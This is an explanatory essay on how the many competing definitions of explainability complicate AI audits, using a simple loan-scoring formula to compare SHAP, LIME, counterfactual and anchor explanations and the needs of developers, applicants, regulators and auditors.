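# The many meanings of explainability and what they do to AI audits

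## AI audits and explanation methods

An AI system is explainable, roughly, if people can account for its outputs. Laws, technical standards and company policies require explainability of systems that help decide on loans, jobs and medical care. An AI audit is one way to check such a requirement. The auditor examines the system against stated criteria, gathers evidence and reports to someone who will rely on the result. An auditor told to check that a system is explainable must first find out what would count as passing. A lender might pass because it can give every refused applicant a reason, or fail because nobody on its staff can predict what the model will do with next month's applications. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe explainability as a key principle of the European Union's AI Act and note that the Act gives no specific guidelines or techniques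 for achieving it in an audit. Researchers also disagree on how to define explainability.

### The parts of an audit

The vocabulary of auditing is older than AI and fairly settled. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and judges how far it meets the criteria. The auditee is the organisation being audited. For an AI system this is usually the provider, which holds the model and supplies its decisions and explanations. A criterion is a requirement against which the auditor judges the system, and it may come from a statute, a standard or the provider's own policy. Evidence consists of verifiable records, statements of fact and other information relevant to the criterion. The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion to reach a finding of conformity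 or nonconformity. Suppose a bank has a policy that its model must not use an applicant's postcode. The auditor submits test applications that differ only in postcode, and the logged decisions are the evidence. If two applications receive different decisions, the finding is nonconformity.

ISO wrote these guidelines for management systems, meaning how an organisation sets and pursues its policies, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence. One of their aims applies directly to AI audits, namely that auditors working independently should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. A criterion that two competent auditors can interpret differently defeats that aim even before they examine the system.

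An internal (or first-party) audit is one that an organisation conducts or commissions on itself. External audits come either from a party with an interest, such as a customer, or from an independent body, such as a certifier or regulator. Internal auditors can examine source code and training data and have faults repaired before release, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders give their work little credence, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors have less access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments of the most capable AI systems rest on public information and public products, and they argue for deep, secure access to what companies keep private. They also propose four levels of assurance, graded by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies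 on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. An explanation from the provider must also be taken on trust until the auditor finds a way to check it.

Financial auditing is the usual model for external audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adapts it into a "criterion audit" and applies this to New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires "bias audits" of certain hiring algorithms. Much of the work is turning the law into criteria that an auditor can apply, because the term "bias", like "explainable", is not specific enough to apply directly.

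AI systems also differ in how fit they are for auditing. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as the "ability of an auditor to obtain accurate and relevant auditable artefacts" to answer concrete questions about an AI system. An artefact is anything that can serve as evidence, from a design document that rarely changes to the logs of a running system. In one of the paper's cases, a federal agency's system used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits. One audit question was how the system's average confidence changed over time for each type of fact. It could be answered from version numbers, timestamps, confidence values and users' corrections, without understanding the model's inner workings. Verma and colleagues also hold that an auditor can evaluate a system against a standard whether or not the system is explainable, although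 explanations help. By the AuditMAI definition, "is it explainable?" is not yet an audit question, because it is too vague for an auditor to know which artefacts to ask for.

### A loan model and two properties to test

Take a lender whose model scores each applicant by a short formula, with every amount in units of $10,000:

score = 2 × income + 3 × savings − 4 × debt

The lender grants the loan if the score is 10 or more. One applicant has an income of 5 ($50,000), savings of 0.4 and a debt of 1. The score is 10 + 1.2 − 4 = 7.2, so the lender refuses.

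*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies audits for feature sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone changes the decision for some input. Two inputs that differ only in that feature form a pair, and the pair is responsive if the model decides the two differently. One responsive pair is enough to make the model sensitive to the feature, and the share of all pairs that are responsive measures how sensitive it is. The refused applicant, who has a debt of 1, and an otherwise identical applicant with a debt of 0.3 form a responsive pair, because the second applicant scores exactly 10 and gets the loan. A linear model with a cut-off, like this one, is sensitive to a feature exactly when the feature's weight is not zero, so the loan model is sensitive to all three of its features, income, savings and debt. The paper gives two cases in which an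 auditor would want to know about sensitivity. A model that detects lung cancer in X-rays may respond to pen marks on the film, and a loan model may respond to a home postcode, which can stand in for race even when the data contain no entry for race.

Demographic parity holds when two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. It depends on the applicants as well as the formula. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men but 40 of the women score 10 or more. Parity fails, even though the model has no input for sex and so cannot be sensitive to it. The same formula might satisfy parity in another town, where applicants have different incomes and debts. An auditor can therefore test feature sensitivity with invented inputs, but needs the real applicants, or a fair sample of them, to test demographic parity.

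### Four accounts of one refusal

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and usually one input, and returns an account of the output. Feature attribution, the most common family, gives each feature a number for its contribution. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, belongs to this family and borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each revelation shifts the expected output, and averages those shifts over every order in which the features could appear. In symbols, the attribution of feature *i* is

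$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the output one expects when only the features in *S* are known. For a linear model with independent features the sum collapses to something a clerk could compute: the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Let the average applicant have an income of 4, savings of 1 and a debt of 0.5, and hence a score of 9. The refused applicant's income then contributes 2 × (5 − 4) = +2, the savings 3 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.8 and the debt −4 × (1 − 0.5) = −2. The three add up to −1.8, which is the step from 9 down to 7.2.

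These numbers are easy to misread. An applicant with an income of 4 would get an attribution of zero for income, even though income has a weight of 2 and is a sensitive feature. Attributions also depend on the reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, including the choice of reference point. The refused applicant's income contributed +2 before, but it contributes −2 when the comparison is with a typical successful applicant, say one with an income of 6, savings of 1.5 and a debt of 0.4, and both numbers are correct for their reference points.

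When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose how to fill in the features not yet revealed. The analyst can draw them from the whole population or only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already revealed. The second method can give an attribution to a postcode that the model ignores, because knowing the postcode changes the income one would expect. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations ranked the features in the same order.

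*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another attribution method. LIME generates variations on the input, collects the model's output for each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It needs only the model's outputs. If the linear model is fitted to the loan model's score on the raw features, it recovers the weights 2, 3 and −4. If it is fitted to the yes-or-no decision, its weights depend on how far the variations are from the original. The nearest point at which the decision changes is about 0.52 units from the applicant, so if every variation is closer than that, all of them are refusals and every weight in the linear model is zero.

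LIME can expose a bad model if used with some care. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class.

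A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it for people affected by decisions, who may care less about how a model works than about what they could change. A search procedure looks for the input closest to the original that produces the target output. With straight-line distance, the refused applicant's closest counterfactual changes each input in proportion to the model's weights. It has $1,931 more income, $2,897 more savings and $3,862 less debt, which gives a score of exactly 10.

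The result depends on how "close" is defined. If debt is recorded in thousands of dollars and the other units stay the same, the same search returns $4,255 more income, $6,383 more savings and $85 less debt. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in dollars instead of the straight-line distance, the answer is to pay off $7,000 of debt and change nothing else. Wachter and colleagues also suggest using absolute changes, but they divide each one by the feature's typical spread in the data so that the choice of units doesn't affect the result.

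Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on law-school records to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They then generated counterfactuals for five students, showing what changes would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. For the two Black students, the counterfactuals changed both race and exam score. For the three white students, they changed only the exam score. The network was sensitive to race, but an auditor who saw only the white students' explanations would have had no sign of it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute is evidence that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves the attribute unchanged is not evidence that the decision didn't. They expect large-scale statistics to be more useful for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

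The last method explains a decision by giving conditions under which it almost always stays the same, whatever the values of the other features. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call a rule made of such conditions an anchor. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples inputs that satisfy the candidate rules, checks the model's decisions on them and keeps the candidate with the highest precision, meaning the share of inputs that get the same decision as the one being explained. It stops when the samples show with enough confidence that the precision exceeds a threshold, which was 95 per cent in their experiments. Other things being equal, a rule is better if it has more coverage, meaning that it applies to more inputs.

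"Income at most 5, savings at most 0.4, debt at least 1" is a valid anchor for the refusal, since nobody who meets it can score above 7.2. It is not the widest one, because the refusal would still be certain with income up to just under 6.4. If hardly anyone with a low income and a large debt has much in savings, "income at most 5, debt at least 1" may also pass the 95 per cent test. A feature's absence from an anchor therefore does not show that the model ignores it, though its presence can be informative. For a model of re-arrest after prison, one anchor included the conditions "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues judged that model unfair for use in bail decisions.

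| | Income | Savings | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | +2 | +3 | −4 | |
| Average applicant | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Refused applicant | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 7.2 |
| SHAP attribution | +2 | −1.8 | −2 | −1.8 in total |
| Change in the closest counterfactual | +0.19 | +0.29 | −0.39 | +2.8 in total |
| Anchor | at most 5 | at most 0.4 | at least 1 | at most 7.2 |

All four methods give local explanations, which each account for one decision. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. A local explanation is a poor substitute for a global one because a feature that matters across the population may have no effect on the decision about a particular applicant, and vice versa. The four methods are also post-hoc, meaning that analysts apply them after training, to models that people cannot interpret directly.

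Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The loan model is simple enough that an auditor who has the formula can read its feature sensitivity off three weights without computing SHAP values. Few models are this simple, and even the toy network for law students, with three inputs, has 941 weights. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues thought that almost no readable rule-based system was suitable for text or images, because these have so many features. To get from local explanations to a global one, they use a method they had built as a companion to LIME, which chooses a small set of representative inputs and explains each of them. The auditor has to infer what the model does with the inputs in between.

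## What researchers mean by explainability

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops and studies explanation methods, would disagree about whether the lender's model was explainable even if the lender attached SHAP values, a counterfactual and an anchor to every refusal. Some would inspect the formula, some would read the lender's letters, and others would ask applicants what they had understood.

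### Five definitions and the loan model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used "interpretability" to mean two things: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about an output without necessarily showing the mechanism behind it. Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep networks.

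The loan model is simulatable, since it takes three multiplications, some addition and a comparison with 10. It is also decomposable, because each $10,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 4 points. The formula alone does not establish whether the model is algorithmically transparent, because it does not show how the lender arrived at the weights. Lipton warns against trusting linear models just because they are linear. Nobody can simulate one that has several hundred inputs, and the weights lose their plain meaning when the inputs are heavily processed. Even weights with a plain meaning can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

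Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or show something to people "in understandable terms". They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and most of their paper is about how to test for interpretability. The most demanding test uses real users and a real task. For the loan model, lawyers might look for discrimination in the lender's decisions with and without the explanation. A less demanding test gives ordinary people the formula and an applicant, and asks them to predict the decision or say what would have to change to reverse it. The least demanding test involves no people and counts something, such as the number of non-zero weights, which is three for the loan model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such a count is most appropriate once experiments have shown that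 people understand that class of model.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021), Miller adopted an earlier definition, in which a system is explainable to the extent that observers can understand what caused its decision. Miller found that people rarely want the complete cause. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes picked out from many. Suppose the refused applicant asks why a neighbour got a loan. The answer is the debt if the neighbour differs only in having a lower debt of 0.3, or the savings if the neighbour differs only in having savings of 1.4. Both answers correctly explain the same refusal. Hearing that the lender refuses most people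 with that much debt would satisfy the applicant less, because people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a cause behind them.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give two definitions. The first, from an earlier survey, treats an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both "an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". Under the second, their own, an AI is explainable to a given audience if it supplies details or reasons that make the way it works "clear or easy to understand". The loan model produces only a decision, so someone would have to add a component that gives reasons to meet this definition. The second definition also omits the word "accurate". An auditor who measured only how clear applicants found their letters could pass a lender whose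 letters were wrong, even though false reasons arguably don't make clear how a system works.

Sokol and Flach define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". People reach that understanding by reasoning about transparent information using what they already know. Their example is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. Someone who knows how to read a small tree can understand it. A very large tree is just as transparent, but most people can't reason about it and need an algorithm to search it for them, for instance to find a similar case with a different outcome. Sokol and Flach would test understanding by questioning people, as a teacher does. An auditor could ask the refused applicant whether paying off $5,000 of debt would have been enough. It would not, because the score would be 9.2. An applicant who knows the three weights but cannot work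 this out does not understand the scoring.

Suppose the lender keeps the formula on file, where its staff can read it, but sends refused applicants a letter containing only the word "refused".

| Definition | What the auditor would examine | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton, transparency | The formula and the training procedure | Simulatable and decomposable; training unknown |
| Lipton, post-hoc explanation | Any further information about the output | Fails, since the lender supplies none |
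| Doshi-Velez and Kim | How people perform on a task | Likely to pass with staff, fails with applicants |
| Miller | How well an observer grasps the cause | High for staff, close to zero for applicants, with no pass mark |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, own definition | Reasons produced for a given audience | Fails for applicants |
| Sokol and Flach | Answers to questions about new cases | Fails for applicants, unknown for staff until someone asks them |

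### Explainability and interpretability

Strictly speaking, Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, were defining interpretability, and researchers disagree about how, or whether, it differs from explainability. Lipton treats explanation as one of two branches of interpretability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat explainability as the broader concept because it includes anything done to clarify how a model works, while interpretability is a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) also treats explainability as the more general idea, covering or enabling interpretability, but presents this as an intuition rather than a formal distinction. Miller uses both words for the same property, which a system has if it takes people's ability to understand its decisions into account when computing them.

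Other researchers treat the two as competing approaches. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, contrasts building interpretable models with explaining black boxes, which are models whose workings people cannot see or follow. As Sokol and Flach describe this position, an interpretable model obeys constraints that come from knowledge of its domain, and an approximation of a black box should not be called interpretable. The loan model obeys one such constraint, because more debt never raises the score. Suppose a bank's policy requires an "interpretable" model, and the bank uses a neural network with SHAP values. The bank can argue that it complies in Lipton's sense, since SHAP values are a post-hoc interpretation, but it plainly doesn't comply in Rudin's sense.

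Attempts to resolve this have tended to add more definitions. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, quotes other authors' distinctions between the two words to show that they disagree, then proposes another, which it admits is not ideal. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms that authors often use interchangeably, including "intelligibility", "transparency" and "justification", and note that many definitions are circular, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". The vocabulary of the definitions is fairly stable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) compared the words that papers use to define "explanation", "XAI" and "explainability", and found "system", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user" in definitions of all three. Researchers agree on most of the elements of a definition, but disagree about who must understand what,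 and how well.

### Transparency and traceability

Researchers also define transparency in different ways. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it without further help. Sokol and Flach say transparency supplies information, which may or may not lead to understanding. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) treats transparency as a goal that designers can reach either with an interpretable model or with explanations of an uninterpretable one. It also records the view that explainability differs from transparency because one can explain a decision without knowing every step of the computation.

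Sokol and Flach, following Rudin, note that a system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to follow. If the lender treated its three weights as a trade secret, its model would be opaque to every applicant, even though a schoolchild could work through it. Publishing the 941 weights of the small network for law students in the previous section would end any secrecy but leave nearly everyone as puzzled as before. An auditor can check disclosure by comparing what the provider has released with what it was supposed to release, but needs a different kind of evidence to check whether the release enables anyone to account for a decision.

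A decision is traceable if records let someone later reconstruct which version of the model made it, from which inputs and under which settings. The permit-reading system in the previous section was traceable because of its logs. A lender might log every decision in full and still have nobody who can say why the model refuses people. If it instead published its formula but kept no logs, anyone could explain how the formula works, but nobody could show that it was the one in use last March.

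### Ambiguous, under-specified and over-specified

These definitions can cause three kinds of problem for an auditor. A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings and nothing in the text shows which one the writer intends, like "bank" in "meet me at the bank". A use of a word is under-specified if its meaning is clear but it leaves open exactly what is required, as in "the letter must be short", which sets no maximum length. A word is over-specified if nothing can meet all its requirements at once, as in an order for a map that shows every house in the country and fits on a postage stamp.

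For explanations, this can be put more exactly. Take one system, and let the word carry requirements 1 to *n*. Let *Sᵢ* be the set of possible explanations of that system that satisfy requirement *i*. The word is over-specified for the system if no explanation belongs to all the sets:

$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n = \varnothing$$

The term "explainability" is under-specified if the text does not determine which explanations belong to one of the sets. It is ambiguous if the text does not determine which list of requirements applies.

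Lipton writes that the task of interpretation "appears underspecified", and Sokol and Flach say much the same of the problem that explanation methods are meant to solve. That is fair of most single uses of "explainability", but there is a good case that the uses taken together over-specify it. Three of the demands above are that an explanation be accurate for every applicant, be comprehensible, and pick out one or two causes. Even for the loan model, no explanation can meet all three. The model is sensitive to income, savings and debt, so each of these features has a responsive pair of applicants. An explanation that omits a feature gives both applicants in that pair the same answer and is wrong about one of them. An explanation that is accurate for every applicant must therefore mention all three features, which is more than one or two causes.

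No single author asks for all of this. The conflict comes from combining different authors' requirements, and the lender can avoid it by giving the auditor the formula and the applicant a sentence about debt. But a rule that just says "explainable" does not state that the lender may meet two requirements with two separate explanations.

The pair "accurate proxy" and "comprehensible" is a harder test of the argument because both requirements come from a single definition. The loan model meets both, since its formula is an exact proxy for itself and anyone who can do arithmetic can follow it, so the requirements do not contradict each other. Suppose the lender then adds 40 yes-or-no questions to the application form, with each yes adding 0.1 to the score and each no subtracting 0.1. The model is sensitive to every one of them, so by the same reasoning as before, an exact proxy has to include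 all 43 features. If the audience can take in at most ten, no explanation is both exact and comprehensible, and the definition is over-specified for this model.

The lender could use the old three-feature formula as a summary. Assume that the answers to the new questions are independent and that yes and no are equally likely. The summary then gives the wrong decision about four times in a million for an applicant whose three-feature score is 7.2, but 44 per cent of the time for one whose score is 9.9. Whether such a summary is an "accurate proxy" depends on how much error one allows and for which applicants. The definition doesn't specify either, or how much the audience can take in. If these limits are strict, no explanation can be both accurate enough and simple enough once enough features matter. A definition without limits lets a provider choose whichever ones its explanations meet.

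Even "accurate" can mean several things. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) discuss tests of faithfulness for heat maps that mark the parts of an image a model relied on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. One test is to scramble the model's weights and check whether the map changes. Another is to alter the marked parts of the image and observe the output, and a third is to retrain the model without those parts. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is faithful. An explanation can also be accurate and comprehensible but not very useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a map that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, but adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

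### How often papers define the term

Moshkovitz and colleagues also measured how common different definitions are. They searched the abstracts of papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to 2025 for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining machine learning models and to answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The questions covered what a paper claimed to do, not whether it succeeded.

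By this count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11 per cent contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. About 20 per cent emphasised theory, but the theory mostly addressed side issues. While 56 per cent reported experiments on faithfulness, which test whether an explanation is accurate, only 11 per cent included a study with human users to test whether people understand it.

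The 11 per cent figure for definitions is rough. To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88 per cent), but with so small a sample the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. There were 20 questions, so each was checked barely more than once on average. If the model wrongly credited one paper in ten with a definition, that would account for most of the 11 per cent, but if it overlooked definitions, the true share is higher. The question also asked for a mathematical definition, so a careful verbal one like Sokol and Flach's would not count. Still, the figure was low at all six conferences, between 7 and 16 per cent. It was lower again in two neighbouring fields, where the same procedure found no formal definitions among papers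 from a 2025 computer vision conference and about 4 per cent at a language-processing one.

The same group surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 methods between them. Of all 34 respondents, 44 per cent said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

### Whether the field needs a definition

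Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe two camps. One tries to define the field's terms, and the other considers this futile, counterproductive or unnecessary. Longo and colleagues side with the first. At a minimum, they want every author to state what the terms mean in their own paper, and ideally they want the field to compare existing usages and settle on one. They count Lipton among the sceptics, even though Lipton says that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition.

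Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, defend having many definitions of explainability. They compare it with the bicycle, which took many forms, including one with a huge front wheel, before riders and makers settled on two wheels of equal size. Language researchers often explain an answer with a piece of text and image researchers with a heat map, and each group evaluates its explanations accordingly. Imposing a single definition early, when most work was aimed at developers and data scientists, might have left no room for later work on explanations for everyone else. Ehsan and Riedl also point out that AI researchers made a lot of progress without agreeing on what intelligence is. They still ask authors to define explainability precisely and justify their definition.

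This is a reasonable policy for research, where an author can choose a meaning and state it. An auditor, however, has to apply the meaning in the criterion. If the criterion only says "explainable", two auditors can follow Ehsan and Riedl's advice, state their definitions precisely and still reach opposite findings about the lender. The lack of agreement also causes problems outside auditing. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, blame it for a mismatch between the explanations systems produce and those people need for their various purposes.

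Practitioners seem to manage without a definition. About three-quarters of the 34 surveyed said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond, and they cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. They also think it unlikely that agreement will emerge from building more methods. Deep learning worked before anyone had a theory of it, but its researchers could see their models' accuracy improve on shared benchmarks, and XAI has no comparable measure of progress.

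In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) goes further and disputes the widespread agreement that black boxes pose an important problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim grant part of this. They see no need for explanations where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long use has shown that a system works, and give sorting mail by postal code as an example. Some audit questions, such as whether the bank's model in the previous section used postcodes, can also be answered without an explanation. That is a good argument for writing "must not use postcodes" into the bank's policy instead of "must be explainable", but it doesn't help an auditor whose criterion already includes the word "explainable".

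## Who asks for an explanation and what they need it for

An explanation answers somebody's question, and people ask different questions about the same decision. Preece, Harborne and colleagues argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) that AI researchers have no agreed meaning for "explainable" because several communities use the word, each with its own reasons for wanting an explanation. The same problem arose in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when engineers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules and could produce a trace of their reasoning. Developers wanted explanations to help them test the systems, and users wanted reasons to trust them. Developers found the traces hard to interpret, and users could make little sense of them, because experts in the subject did not reason that way.

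### Role, audience and capability

Gilpin and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by its functional role, audience and capability. Functional role is what someone will use the explanation for. Audience is the person who receives it and what they already know about the subject and the system. Capability is the information available to the system that produces the explanation.

Their main example is a self-driving car that drives into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, to improve it. The passenger may only need to know that the car was avoiding a pedestrian. A court wants to establish who is responsible for the damage, so it needs the rules behind the decision. Gilpin and colleagues say that an explanation made for one of these roles is useless for the others. That goes too far, since a court might well call the developer as a witness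 and ask what the sensors had detected. But the developer's account does not address responsibility, so the court would still have to connect the sensor readings to that question.

People with the same purpose can also need different explanations because they know different things. When a system diagnoses a patient from an X-ray, Gilpin and colleagues would show a radiologist the visual features behind the diagnosis but give other doctors an interpretation.

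People can get only the explanations that someone is able to give. The loan model's formula contains a weight of −4 for debt but no reason for it, so an applicant who asks why debt counts for more than savings needs an answer from the lender's staff or from records of how the model was trained. A lender that buys its model from a supplier may not know the reason either. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites a British survey of financial firms in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

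Readers' satisfaction is not a reliable test of an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues cite research from 1978 in which people accepted reasons that had the form of an explanation but no content. A letter that says "we refused your loan because you did not qualify" gives a reason of this kind.

Preece and colleagues divide the people who want explanations into four communities. Developers want them for testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand how deep neural networks work. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurances of fairness and accountability. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output, or justifying what they did. The users of an insurer's pricing tool include the staff who operate it, the company's director and the clients. Preece and colleagues warn against overgeneralising, but suggest that developers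 and theorists care more about whether a system was built correctly, which requires a view of its inner workings. They suggest that users and ethicists care more about what the system does, for which post-hoc explanations are often enough.

Auditors don't fit neatly into this scheme. Some audit criteria concern what a system does, like the bank's rule against using postcodes, and others concern how the provider built it. An earlier list by the same group had six roles instead of four communities, including the system examiner, such as an auditor or ombudsman. The older list is more useful for auditing because it keeps examiners separate. An examiner may want assurance of fairness, as ethicists do, but also has to defend a finding with evidence.

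### Five people and one refusal

At least five people might ask about the lender's refusal of the applicant who scored 7.2 when the pass mark was 10.

| Person | Question | An answer that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model wrong about applicants like this one? | Repayment records of past borrowers with similar debts, compared with their scores |
| Loan officer | Should I override the refusal, and what do I tell the applicant? | The score is 2.8 points short, and debt counts most against the applicant |
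| Applicant | What would get me the loan? | Paying off $7,000 of debt |
| Regulator | Do lenders treat groups of customers fairly? | Approval rates for men and women, from this lender and others |
| Auditor | Does this system meet the stated criterion? | For the rule against using postcodes, decisions on test applications that differ only in postcode |

Most of these answers are of little use to the other people in the table. Approval rates don't help an applicant get a loan, and a developer who suspects the weight on debt is too high can't use the $7,000 figure to check, because the figure comes from that weight.

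An accurate answer to an applicant can still leave an auditor without enough information. Suppose the lender secretly subtracts 1 point from the score of anyone who lives in a certain district. Two applicants have the same finances as the refused applicant, and one of them lives in the district. The lender tells the one outside the district that paying off $7,000 of debt would have been enough, and tells the one inside it that they would have needed to pay off $9,500. Both letters are true and both applicants can act on them, but neither letter mentions the district, so the applicants have no reason to suspect that it matters. An auditor who had both letters and both application forms could see that the applicants differed only in their address.

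Explanations written for specialists fail applicants in a different way. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), using credit scoring as its example, says some explanations make sense only to readers who know higher mathematics or a good deal about AI. Lenders can't expect that knowledge of the public, or even of their own staff. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. One had shown SHAP plots to a bank's business team, which did not understand them because it was used to regression coefficients. The interviewee had to translate the plots by hand into simpler descriptions of how each feature affected the score.

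Evite and colleagues also found that the right level of detail depends on how far back someone traces a decision. At the last step, the end user gets a short reason such as "no, because your balance is too low". Developers and auditors who trace the decision through earlier steps need more technical explanations. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' network and mostly from European institutions, so the study shows that these mismatches happen but not how often they do.

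### What an auditor needs

An auditor has to reach a finding about a system, usually about all its decisions over some period. Gilpin and colleagues say that auditors and regulators need explanations that help them make comparisons and review aggregate performance, along with a trail of the machine and human decisions behind it. Auditors also need repeatability, since ISO aims for auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions.

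Explanations of single cases do not always add up to an account of many. An auditor might try averaging the SHAP values of every applicant. In the loan model, each attribution is proportional to how far the applicant is from the average, so over all *N* applicants the attributions for a feature cancel out:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_i\,(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i) = 0$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight of feature *i*, *xᵢⱼ* is applicant *j*'s value for it and *x̄ᵢ* is the average value. The result is zero for income, savings and debt, although the model is sensitive to all three, and it would also be zero for a feature that the model ignored.

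Averaging within groups is more informative. If the 100 men in the earlier example have average savings of 1.2 and the 100 women 0.8, the attribution for savings averages +0.6 for the men and −0.6 for the women. Savings therefore account for 1.2 points of the difference between the two groups' average scores. For this, the auditor needs attributions for every applicant, all computed with the same reference point, and a record of each applicant's sex, which is not among the model's inputs.

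Averaging explanations may not work for images. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that used heat maps to check a model for detecting when drivers smile. Its engineers could judge the maps for one video but not for 100 million frames. An average map would have been meaningless, because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next.

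An auditor also needs to cover the whole system, including how it treats rare kinds of applicant. If one applicant in 100 lives in the district with the secret penalty, an auditor who reads 50 refusal letters chosen at random has roughly a 60 per cent chance of seeing none from that district. Reading more letters helps, but the auditor would find the penalty much faster by submitting test applications that vary the address.

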